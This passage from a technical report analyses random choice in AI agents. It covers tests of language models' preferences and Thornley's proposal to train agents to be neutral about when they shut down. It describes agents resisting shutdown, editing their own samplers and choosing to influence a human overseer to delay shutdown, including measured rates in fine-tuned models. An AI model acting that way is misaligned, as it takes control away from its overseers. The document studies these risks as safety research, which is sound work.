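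The agent accepts more often than not when κ exceeds about 0.45. Fudenberg and Strzalecki find the same threshold in an everyday example, where a reader can subscribe to a magazine or decide about each issue separately. If the reader would skip 27 percent of the issues, subscribing becomes the more likely choice once κ is above 0.45, because the burden of deciding each time then outweighs the benefit of being able to skip.

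The charge corrects for duplicates only in special cases, because it depends on the number of entries on the menu, including copies. At κ = 1, the menu with utilities 1 and 0 is worth 0.620. Replacing the better option with nine copies of itself raises that to 0.935, and replacing the worse one with nine copies lowers it to 0.159, so the coding agent would still gain by copying its best tool. Merging equivalent actions, as Baram and colleagues do, deals with duplicates directly, but someone has to work out which actions are equivalent.

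### A penalty for leaving a reference model

Developers of language models often replace the bonus for randomness with a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, give the value of a menu under this objective as

β ln Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the probability of y under the reference model, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference model chooses uniformly and β = 1, this is the menu-size charge with κ = 1. If it divides one option's probability among that option's copies, the copies change nothing. Ten equal ways to continue are worth 0, and the chance of shutdown stays wherever the reference model had it.

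This objective can also give an agent a reason to keep its randomness. With a uniform reference model and β = 1, softmax over utilities 1 and 0 scores 0.620. Always taking the first option scores 0.307, a reward of 1 minus a penalty of ln 2. So an agent that pursued this objective would turn down the engineer's offer, and it would not prefer longer menus. That looks like the best combination available to a designer of softly optimizing agents, but it depends on the agent having closeness to the reference model as one of its goals. If the penalty is only a deduction that the agent could avoid by changing its program, it should accept the offer.

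Training with such a penalty does not determine which of these the resulting model resembles. The penalty shapes the probabilities of the text the model produces in training, but a model can match those probabilities closely and still give no weight to the penalty when it faces an unfamiliar choice about its own code.

### What designers choose and what a test could show

Designers influence the reading mainly through the rule they use to value later menus. Suppose a later choice is between utilities of 1 and 0. Standard Q-learning, which Rawat and Rust describe, values that choice at the higher utility, 1, even while the agent is exploring at random. An agent trained this way plans as if its noise were about to stop, so it expects no gain from removing it. The second remedy of Yu and colleagues uses the average under the agent's own random choices, 0.731. This is the error reading, under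 which the agent would gain by removing its noise. Ordinary soft actor-critic uses 1.313, so its agent would lose by removing its noise. All three agents can use softmax to choose their actions.

An agent that values its future randomness through an entropy bonus has a reason to keep choosing randomly, but also a reason to avoid shutdown and collect options. Leaving the bonus out of the agent's plans removes both reasons. For now, leaving it out is probably the safer default, because designers can more easily prevent an agent from editing its sampler than foresee every way it could gain options.

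To find out which kind of agent they have, engineers need to observe its choices between menus. Exact duplicates are more informative than varied options, because an ordinary maximizer that expects to learn something also prefers varied options but has no use for duplicates. Suppose engineers give the agent twenty choices between a room with one button and a room with ten copies of that button. A dynamic-logit agent with κ = 0 chooses the room with ten copies at least 16 times with probability 0.97, whereas an agent that places no value on copies does so with probability 0.006.

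Another test varies when the agent chooses instead of how many options it has. The agent will receive one of ten equally good outcomes at step 10, and it can pick the outcome at step 1 or wait until step 10. A maximizer would rather wait if it expects to learn more about the outcomes, and is otherwise indifferent. Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that an agent with κ = 0 prefers to choose early, because it treats choosing as a benefit and discounting makes it want that benefit sooner. At γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, it would choose early 78 percent of the time.

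## Do language models choose as random utility models predict?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted a random utility model to the choices of 23 language models. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". To cancel any bias toward one position, they asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers.

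Mazeika and colleagues then gave every outcome a base utility and an independent normal shock, and fitted the utilities and shock sizes to the answers. The fit was better for larger language models. In the largest ones, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes. They concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

Other researchers soon adopted the method. In *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), Autenrieth asked a model to compare every pair of 144 scenarios (10,296 pairs) ten times, and took a good fit as a sign of coherent preferences. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts and gives every concept a shock of the same size.

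Autenrieth counted a prediction as correct if it fell on the same side of one half as the observed frequency. By that standard, a prediction of 55 percent is correct even when the language model chooses the option 95 percent of the time. The score shows that one ranking predicts most of the majority choices, but not that a random utility model predicts the choice probabilities accurately. Three studies from 2026 test those probabilities more closely.

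### What the sampler guarantees

A language model draws each token by softmax over its scores for the possible next tokens. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a one-token answer therefore follows a random utility model exactly, with the scores as base utilities. They prove this with the integral from the second section, so no experiment could refute it.

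But this utility belongs to tokens in one prompt, and a preference is supposed to be about what the tokens stand for. Suppose "A" stands for a cautious investment and "B" for a risky one. If the model has a stable preference between the two investments, the gap between their scores should stay the same when the labels are swapped, the wording changes, or a third investment is added. The architecture doesn't ensure this, because the model computes new scores for every prompt. If the scores can change freely, the utilities are menu-dependent and can fit any pattern of choices.

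Some common sampling settings break even the token-level result. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold. Suppose three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0, with τ = 1 and a threshold of 0.7. When only the best two are available, the sampler keeps just the best, which has probability 0.731. Adding the worst option lowers that probability to 0.665, so the sampler keeps the middle option too. The middle option's probability of being chosen therefore rises from zero to 0.27, which violates regularity in the same way as the quantilizer. Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by turning top-p off.

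### Twelve models choose portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested seven models with downloadable weights and five proprietary ones. Each question offered two portfolios, described by expected return (2 to 18 percent) and standard deviation (10 to 55 percent), and the model had to answer with one letter. They read the scores directly from the downloadable models, but had to estimate probabilities for most of the proprietary ones from 20 to 50 repeated answers. They presented each menu in both orders and, for most tests, averaged the two score gaps to remove the effect of position.

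They ran six tests, each scored from 0 to 1. Two of them produced perfect scores for all twelve models. In the monotonicity test, one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, and the model had to favour it. In the continuity test, a portfolio changed gradually from worse than a reference portfolio to better, and the model's preference had to cross over somewhere along the way. The other four scores varied:

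| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
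| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

Completeness here means only the probability that the model gives one of the permitted letters. Transitivity is the share of triples in which a model that favours a over b and b over c also favours a over c. Claude 4.5 Haiku violated transitivity in one triple out of seven. Some of that may be chance, because each probability came from 25 answers per menu. But Claude 4.6 Sonnet was sampled just as often and never violated it.

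The reflexivity test offers the same portfolio under both letters. Softmax over the values of the portfolios would choose each letter half the time, for a score of 1, but most of the models nearly always chose the same letter. As Buchanan and Foster say, this has no economic consequence, since the model ends up with the same portfolio either way. But their appendix shows that position also affected choices between different portfolios. In the seven downloadable models, position never determined the choice when one portfolio was plainly better. It determined 14 percent of choices that traded return against risk, and 42 percent of choices between portfolios that were about equally attractive.

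The position effect also varies between sets of menus, so an analyst can't measure it once and subtract it. Qwen 3 (8B) favoured the first option on one set of menus and, more strongly, the second on menus drawn at random from the same grid.

### When a useless option changes the odds

The last column of the table is the most relevant to softmax. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than the first two and checked whether the odds between those two stayed the same. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds. GPT-4o's 0.301 corresponds to a factor of 5.6, and Gemma 4's 0.122 to about 15.

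A failure of independence rules out softmax with fixed utilities but not all other random utility models, as the bus commuter example showed. Shifts this large can rule those out too. Suppose a model chooses equally between two portfolios, and adding the useless third one multiplies the odds in favour of one of them by 5.6. If the model picks the useless portfolio no more often than the less favoured one, the favoured portfolio's probability rises from 50 percent to at least 74 percent. That violates regularity, so no fixed random utility model could produce it.

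The marks for independence don't show how often such cases occur, because the same factor of 5.6 could take a probability from 99.9 to 99.98 percent. They also penalize decisive models. Gemma 4's scores respond about 38 times as strongly to a difference in expected return as those of Llama 3.1 (8B), and Gemma 4 has the lowest mark for independence while Llama 3.1 (8B) has the highest. When Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of one model to have the same preferences at different strengths, the mark fell from 0.948 to 0.496 as the intended strength quadrupled. So the column is better evidence that every model's odds shift than of which models are the least consistent.

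### Risk aversion, measured and installed

Buchanan and Foster then estimated each model's attitude to risk. They assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, has utility

μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where a positive β means risk aversion. This avoids the problem from the section on uncertain outcomes, in which a more risk-averse softmax agent can gamble more, because here the gap in utility always moves in one direction as β rises.

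All twelve models had a positive β, from 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Suppose one portfolio returns 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30. The fitted formula predicts that Qwen 3 (8B) would choose the riskier portfolio about 67 percent of the time and Ministral 3 about 38 percent. Someone who chooses between these models to manage investments is therefore also choosing a risk attitude, probably without knowing it.

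It is less clear how much of this comes from the model rather than the wording of the question. When Buchanan and Foster reworded the question, Ministral's β fell from 0.011 to 0.004, close to most of the others. Presenting the same facts in a compact table lowered β for Llama 3.1 (8B) from 0.009 to 0.00015, which is practically risk neutral. Gemma 4's β barely changed. β stayed positive for every downloadable model under all three wordings, so general risk aversion is fairly secure for questions of this kind, though the differences between models are much less so.

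They also trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two chosen attitudes, β = 0.0001 and β = 0.0045. On new menus, the trained models had estimated values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. These estimates miss their targets by 13 percent and 1 percent, which are small differences but slightly larger than the margins of error. Reflexivity rose above 0.98 in both models.

Both the risk attitude and penalties in the training contributed to the better reflexivity. The training penalized the model for favouring a letter when the portfolios were identical, and for changing the odds when a useless third option appeared. An earlier training objective, which concentrated on matching the target utilities, gave independence scores of only 0.587 and 0.355. With the penalties, the scores were 0.800 for the more risk-averse model and 0.948 for the other. Designers can apparently train an agent to follow softmax with fixed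 utilities, at least where they can list the menus that matter.

### One ranking or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one ranking plus noise can explain a model's choices. They had seven downloadable models compare every pair of 50 items on each of four tasks. The tasks were to choose the city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier joke, and the person a runaway car should hit. The first two tasks had right answers. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders.

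Their test relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which every independent-shock model satisfies. They measured how much the choices violated it, then simulated how much violation sampling error would produce if the choices came from a single noisy ranking. The observed violation was larger than the simulated one in nearly every case. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

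Mixing different wordings or orders could create such patterns, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test with one wording and one order at a time. The excess persisted in every case, but its size varied greatly. The typical excess was 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is statistically significant but too small to be of practical interest.

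Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but this is true only of what this report calls independent-shock models. Random utility models in the general sense can violate even weak stochastic transitivity, as the agent with the rankings abc, bca and cab did. The study therefore refutes only the model with one fixed ranking and identical, independent noise, not random utility in general.

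A violation of the strong form of transitivity doesn't even rule out every model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because they let the size of the shock differ between outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the shock to the best has a standard deviation of 2 while the others have 0.5. The middle outcome beats the worst 92 percent of the time, but the best beats the worst only 83 percent of the time. This violates the strong form even though there is only one ranking. But unequal shocks can't produce a cycle of majority choices like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

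Chawla and colleagues propose an alternative, a mixture model, that is also a random utility model. For each answer, it draws one of up to five sets of utilities, then either picks either option with equal probability or chooses by softmax. To test the model, they withheld all the answers about some pairs, fitted it to the rest, and predicted the withheld answers. The mixture did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

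This prediction test is stronger evidence than the transitivity test, because of a detail in the design. To avoid always using "A" and "B", Chawla and colleagues labelled the items with random letters, but their published procedure draws the letters once per pair and keeps them for every wording and order. A model that likes some letters better than others would then lean in a random direction on each pair. Three equally funny jokes would form a cycle a quarter of the time, with no second ranking involved. Such leanings could not help anyone predict a pair that was left out of the fit. (Buchanan and Foster tried random tokens as labels and saw no meaningful difference, so the effect may be small anyway.)

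A mixture of rankings doesn't explain every shortfall. OLMo 3 7B had one of the largest shortfalls on half-lives, but the best mixture for that task gave all the weight to a single ranking, so that shortfall must have another cause.

When the fit does use several rankings, they need not represent values. DeepSeek-R1 14B puts Denver 41st among the 50 cities in its main ranking, but third in two others that have a combined weight of 41 percent. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. For the moral dilemmas, they suggest a "parliament of thoughts", in which different rankings represent different systems of value. But each comparison was a separate query, so the data can't show whether a model that answers one question from a given ranking would use the same ranking for the next. This determines whether a trader could exploit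 the model with repeated offers.

### A direct test on moral choices

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested the general model itself. They asked five language models which of two acts was worse. The acts were short descriptions of seven kinds of wrongdoing: violations of authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. In one set, for example, a woman throws her cat across the room and a runner takes a shortcut to win a marathon. There were six sets of descriptions, ranging from more to less serious, and two orders of presentation, so each language model judged all 21 pairs of kinds twelve times.

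They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from the models' output, without averaging over wordings or orders, and then applied three tests. The first was whether the majority choices fit one ranking. The second also required every choice to follow that ranking at least 90 percent of the time. For the third, general test, they enumerated all 5,040 rankings of seven options and searched for a mixture that reproduced the 21 probabilities. The table shows how many of the twelve sets passed each test.

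| Model | One ranking, majority | One ranking, 90 percent | Any mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Only 13 of the 60 sets passed the general test, while 36 passed the majority test. The general test is harder to pass, even though it allows any mixture of rankings and the majority test allows only one, because the majority test doesn't depend on the size of the probabilities. Suppose a model always chooses x over y and y over z but chooses between x and z at random. The majority choices still fit one ranking, but no mixture of rankings can produce these probabilities, because every ranking in the mixture would have to put x above z.

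The general test is very strict when a model is nearly certain. A model that chooses x over y 99 percent of the time, and y over z equally often, must choose x over z at least 98 percent of the time to pass. At 95 percent it would fail, although few people would call those preferences incoherent. The one Llama 4 set that passed the 90 percent test failed the general test. Wasson and colleagues read exact probabilities, so sampling error could not explain a near miss. The count of 13 therefore shows how rarely an exact random utility model exists, but gives little information about how far the other sets are from having one.

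The majority choices are also more consistent than the pass rate may suggest. Sixty percent of sets fit a ranking, compared with about 0.24 percent if majority choices had no structure. A set fails if even one of its 35 triples forms a cycle. Wasson and colleagues list 39 cycles in the 24 failing sets, or just under 2 percent of all the triples they tested. For GPT-5.2 the rate is about 0.5 percent, close to what Mazeika and colleagues reported for their largest models. The two groups therefore disagree less about the choices than about what to call coherent.

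More troubling, swapping the order of the descriptions changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked a woman swerving to run over a squirrel as the worst act in one order and the second least bad in the other, and most of the ranking changed too. A strong position effect can also look like a stable preference. If a model always picked the first description, and the descriptions always came in the same sequence, its choices would fit one ranking perfectly until someone swapped the order.

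Averaging can hide a language model's departures from random utility. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each language model's twelve sets, four of the five passed the general test, including Gemini, which had failed it on every separate set. This can happen because choices that fit no random utility model may fit one once they are averaged, whereas an average of random utility models is always a random utility model. The averaged rankings of all four models that passed put physical care first and loyalty last, much as people do, but people had also rated the physical-care examples as more serious in every set.

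Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, though not over different descriptions of them, so their results are less exposed to this problem. Averaging over order is a reasonable way to estimate what a model would favour if position didn't matter, but it is misleading as a prediction of what the model will do, since a user sees only one order.

### Beyond a single letter

Most of this evidence comes from one-token answers given without reasoning. Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off because they could not otherwise read the probabilities. Buchanan and Foster let four small models write an explanation before choosing, and the position effect grew in all four. In Llama 3.1 (8B), it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log odds. Risk aversion rose in two models and fell in the other two.

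Chawla and colleagues included models that reason before they answer, and these showed violations too. Of these, OLMo 3 7B had the largest shortfall of any model on all four tasks, while GPT-OSS 20B had one of the smaller ones. There is no sign yet that reasoning reliably makes choices more consistent, but the models were small, and nobody has run the same tests on the strongest reasoning systems.

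Reasoning also changes how the token-level result applies, because the probability of a final answer becomes an average over everything the language model might have written first. Each line of reasoning leads to its own scores for the last token, so the answer probabilities are a mixture of softmax choices. This would be a random utility model if the mixture were the same for every menu, but there is little reason to expect that, since a language model reasons about the options it is given.

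A fitted utility might also predict only other forced choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models with the method of Mazeika and colleagues, and predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

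Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better work, since entries written after a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8 percent of comparisons. They also wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, so the stakes had some effect. A model might have doubted that the sponsor existed, or might always write about as well as it can unless told otherwise. Still, an agent that valued these outcomes as goals should have worked harder for the ones it ranked higher, and none of the seven models reliably did.

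For agents that act through tools, even the list of options is uncertain. Buchanan and Foster faced a small version of this problem because the letter A with a space before it is a different token from the letter A without one, so they added the two probabilities together. An agent could write the same command in many more ways, which brings back the problem of duplicate actions. Researchers have to decide which strings of text count as the same action before they can estimate what such an agent prefers.

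## Does random choice about shutdown show that an agent has no preference about it?

Most of the systems in the previous section randomized only because a sampler turned their scores into text. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes deliberately training AI agents to choose at random between shutting down sooner and shutting down later. He hopes that such an agent won't care when it shuts down, and so won't resist being shut down. He intends this as a safeguard in case training gives an agent bad goals, so even an agent that cared only about making paperclips should let people switch it off.

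### Preferences within a length but not between lengths

A trajectory is, roughly, one possible life of an agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) wants agents to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

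The answer depends largely on what "preference" means, and Thornley defines it by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if and only if it would choose between them at random. The exact probabilities don't matter, so an agent that picks X 70 percent of the time lacks a preference just as one that picks it half the time does.

No utility function can represent preferences that satisfy POST. Suppose an agent prefers a long life that earns $5 to a long life that earns $4, and has no preference between either of them and a short life that earns $3. The short life's utility would have to equal two different numbers. The agent's preferences are therefore incomplete by design. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short life and a long one, a slight improvement to either makes the agent prefer it, which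 gives the agent a reason to delay or hasten its shutdown. A POST agent still has no preference between the two lives, however much either improves.

### Why randomizing should mean refusing to pay

An agent that chose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it would still be dangerous. Thornley replies to this concern that a capable agent in the real world never directly chooses how long it runs before shutdown. Its actions only change the probabilities of earlier or later shutdown, and a further principle governs choices between such probabilities.

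Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to pick your flavour, and you lack a preference between the flavours. If the server offers to bias the wheel towards one of them for a dollar, it would be odd to pay. In general, suppose lottery X gives outcomes X₁, …, Xₙ and lottery Y gives outcomes Y₁, …, Yₙ, with every probability strictly between 0 and 1. If an agent lacks a preference between any two of the Xs, finds each Xᵢ at least as good as the matching Yᵢ, and prefers at least one Xᵢ to its Yᵢ, then it prefers X to Y. So the agent won't pay to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them.

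Thornley applies this to an agent that wants paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it stops early with 1 paperclip with probability 0.9, or late with 3 paperclips with probability 0.1. If it resists, it stops early with 0 paperclips with probability 0.1, or late with 2 paperclips with probability 0.9. An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists, because resisting gives 1.8 on average and allowing shutdown gives 1.2. But an agent that follows the principle always allows shutdown, because doing so gives one more paperclip whether the agent stops early or late.

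This protection depends on resistance using up resources. Thornley argues that it nearly always does, since it takes time, energy or computing power. If resistance used none, a POST agent would sometimes resist at random. The principle also doesn't apply if surviving after resistance would be evidence that the agent is powerful. If the agent expected 10 paperclips after resisting and surviving, instead of 2, resisting would no longer be worse at both lengths.

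In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) prove that an agent that breaks the principle follows a dominated policy. Suppose you choose freely between vanilla and chocolate on half of all days, picking each equally often, and spin a fair wheel to decide on the rest. If you always pay a dollar to raise the wheel's chance of vanilla to 90 percent, you get vanilla on 70 percent of days overall. You could get the same 70 percent without paying if you chose vanilla on 90 percent of the days when you choose freely.

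### A reward for varying the length

To train an agent this way, Thornley and colleagues have it play the same small world many times without any memory of earlier rounds. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many earlier rounds had the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect at that length. Choosing the same length again and again raises a and so lowers the reward.

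With two lengths, 32 rounds and λ = 0.9, an agent that collects everything it can earns a total reward of about 15.9 if it always chooses the same length, and an expected total of about 32.7 if it picks each length half the time. An agent that could remember its earlier choices would earn slightly more, 32.9, by alternating, so the method withholds that memory. Thornley and colleagues prove that, with more than one round, every policy that maximizes expected reward chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each.

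They measure these two properties separately. Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects out of those available at the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length in bits, so it is 1 when two lengths are equally likely. Their first agents, each trained in one small grid, reached a neutrality of 0.99 and a usefulness of 0.90. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.20 and 0.94.

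### The April 2026 experiments

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training carries over to new situations. They trained neural networks on 976 small grids with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with new layouts. Each grid contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written versions of the task. In a typical prompt, the model had to pick one of five plans, and it could reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button or a coin worth 4 by pressing it. The 1,000 test prompts used larger coin values than the training prompts.

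| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, reward for varying length | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, reward for varying length | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model, ordinary reward | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Language model, reward for varying length | 1.00 | 0.96 |

(One results table in the paper puts A2C's usefulness with the new reward at 0.742.)

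The randomizing habit generalized to new grids and prompts. An agent that chose one length 79 percent of the time would have a neutrality of 0.75, which counts as no preference under the definition. The networks trained to vary the length they chose were also more useful on the new grids than those trained with the ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomizing kept the networks from memorizing the training grids.

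The usefulness score leaves out what the agent loses by stopping early. With coins worth 2 and 4, a model that always presses the button collects 4, while one that presses it half the time collects 3 on average, yet both score 1. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that this loss has no limit, because a neutral agent keeps randomizing no matter how much it would earn by running longer. The loss is real, but it comes from the neutrality that is meant to make the agent safe.

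Cullen and colleagues also gave the language models 100 prompts about a human overseer who would decide when to shut them down. In the published example, a model that leaves the overseer alone has a 0.9 probability of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 0.1 probability of a late shutdown with 46. If it influences the overseer, it gets 8 coins with an early shutdown or 30 with a late one, but the probability of a late shutdown rises to 0.75. Influencing the overseer therefore gives the model 13 fewer coins if shutdown is early and 16 fewer if it is late, but raises the expected number of coins from 23.5 to 24.5.

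The model trained with the ordinary reward chose influence 91 percent of the time, and the one trained to vary its length chose it 47 percent of the time. That is a large improvement, but an agent that would give up nothing to change the length would never choose influence. With 100 prompts, 47 percent is also indistinguishable from random choice. The model may have learned to pick at random when a question mentions two lengths, which the argument about lotteries was supposed to rule out.

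### The same coin flip from changing wants

An agent can choose a short run and a long run equally often and still care which one it gets. Suppose the two runs have equal base utility, and each receives an independent Gumbel shock with τ = 1. The agent picks each run half the time, so by definition it lacks a preference between them. Now suppose the shocks have already arrived and the agent is about to get the short run, but can give up 1 unit of utility to get the long run instead. It makes the trade if the long run's shock is higher by more than 1, which has probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.269.

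The proof about dominated policies doesn't rule this agent out if its shocks are part of what it wants. In the ice cream example, the agent would pay to bias the wheel only on days when it strongly wanted one flavour. The cheaper policy gives it just as much vanilla, but often on days when it wants chocolate. If the shocks are errors instead, they don't count towards what the agent wants, and the proof succeeds.

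The definition also implies that a strict softmax agent has no preferences at all, not even between a million dollars and nothing, because it gives every option some chance and so never chooses deterministically. It therefore fails the part of POST that requires preferences between trajectories of the same length. The principle against paying never applies to it either, because that principle only covers agents that prefer some outcome to another. In the paperclip example, suppose the agent's base utility ignored the chances of each length and averaged the paperclips at the two lengths. Allowing shutdown would then be worth 2 and resisting 1, but at τ = 1 the agent would still resist 26.9 percent of the time.

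Thornley and colleagues avoid applying softmax to estimated values because they want the probabilities of some actions to fall to zero. But the language model also picks its words by softmax, so training can push the probability of a bad answer very close to zero but not to exactly zero. In practice, the definition therefore needs a threshold.

Suppose we count a choice as deterministic if the agent makes it at least 99 percent of the time, and three options have utilities of 0, 2.5 and 5 at τ = 1. The agent chooses the best option over the worst 99.3 percent of the time, so by this test it prefers the best. When the middle option is paired with either of the others, the agent chooses the better one only 92.4 percent of the time, so by this test it has no preference in either pair. This pattern looks like an incomplete preference, although the agent ranks all three options on a single utility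 scale.

The language model's answers rule out softmax over the number of coins. Pressing the button and taking the smaller coin earns as much as taking that coin without pressing, so a softmax agent would choose the two plans equally often. In 1,000 test prompts, the model with the new reward chose the smaller coin 564 times without pressing and never after pressing.

A different random utility model can still fit these answers. All the plans of one length could share a single shock, as the two buses do in the example of the commuter choosing between them and a car. If that shock were large enough, the agent would rank every long run above every short one about half the time and do the reverse otherwise, always taking the best plan of the length it favoured. It would give up many coins to get that length. It would also influence the overseer about half the time, close to the 47 percent that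 Cullen and colleagues found.

### Thornley's replies

Cullen, Thornley and colleagues defend the definition by arguing that we already talk about people this way. If someone picks A over B 70 percent of the time, they say, it is natural to conclude that the person lacks a preference, because otherwise we would have to say that the person deliberately takes the option they like less 30 percent of the time. This argument overlooks the possibility that the person's preference changes between choices and that they always take the option they like more at the time.

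A better reply is that whether we call it a "preference" matters less than whether the agent will spend resources to get one outcome rather than the other. *The Shutdown Problem* considers the worry that a network's randomness is only "skin-deep", since the network calculates its scores deterministically and the random draw comes at the end. Thornley answers that training will teach a capable agent not to spend resources on changes it doesn't care about. For example, a coffee-fetching agent may take either of two identical cups at random, but it gets a lower reward if it spends its user's money bribing the barista to hand over the left one.

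This is a reasonable prediction about training, but it means the argument no longer rests mainly on random choice. The evidence that an agent won't give something up just to change the chances of shutdown at different times would come from the many situations in which training punished it for doing so. *The Shutdown Problem* also proposes training agents directly on such choices, with a lower reward whenever they make this trade.

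The superficial randomness may even help, because a language model that draws a fresh random number for each word has no lasting shock to act on. But a reader points out in a comment on the essay that the agent could pick a length at random at the start, plan for it, and then harm anyone who threatened the plan. A language model could do this by writing the plan down, since everything it writes afterwards depends on the text so far. In a simple grid, the reward for varying length wouldn't discourage this, because it depends only on the resulting lengths and coins.

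### Indifferent, undecided or changeable

Economists also distinguish between people who choose at random because they are indifferent and people with incomplete preferences, like the traveller torn between Paris and Rome. Thornley and colleagues cite economists and philosophers who argue that incomplete preferences are common in people and sometimes reasonable. Others define a lack of preference as sticking with whatever one already has. Thornley rejects that definition because many choices have no obvious starting point.

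Improving one option helps to tell these cases apart. An indifferent agent that chooses each of two options half the time will switch completely to one that gains 0.1 units of utility. A softmax agent that starts with the same odds, at τ = 1, will choose the improved option 52.5 percent of the time, or 99.3 percent if the gain is 5 units. A POST agent choosing between trajectories of different lengths may keep choosing at random however large the gain.

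By this standard, the fine-tuned language model doesn't look indifferent, because it kept randomizing when the longer run earned 1 to 25 extra coins. But improvements of that size can't distinguish a POST agent from one with very large shocks to each length. A test that distinguishes them has to make the agent give something up.

### Putting a price on the length

A priced-choice test would first confirm that the agent chooses randomly between the two lengths when both are free. It would then let the agent give up something it values at every length, such as one coin, to change the chances of a long run. The table compares a neutral agent, which follows Thornley's principle, with two random utility agents that have equal base utilities for the two lengths and τ = 1. One random utility agent has a separate shock for each length, while the other has one for each available action, as in ordinary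 softmax.

| Offer | Neutral agent | Shocks to lengths | Shocks to actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a coin toss decide, when both lengths are also available | sometimes accepts | never accepts | accepts 33% of the time |
| Pay 1 to raise the chance of a long run from 10% to 90% | never pays | pays 22% of the time | pays 27% of the time |
| Pay 1 and leave the chances unchanged | never pays | never pays | pays 27% of the time |

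The coin toss works as a test because an agent that favours one length at that moment would rather have that length for certain. The offer to pay and get nothing in return checks whether the agent understands the question. If the agent accepts this offer as often as it pays to change its chances, its payments are not evidence of how it values length.

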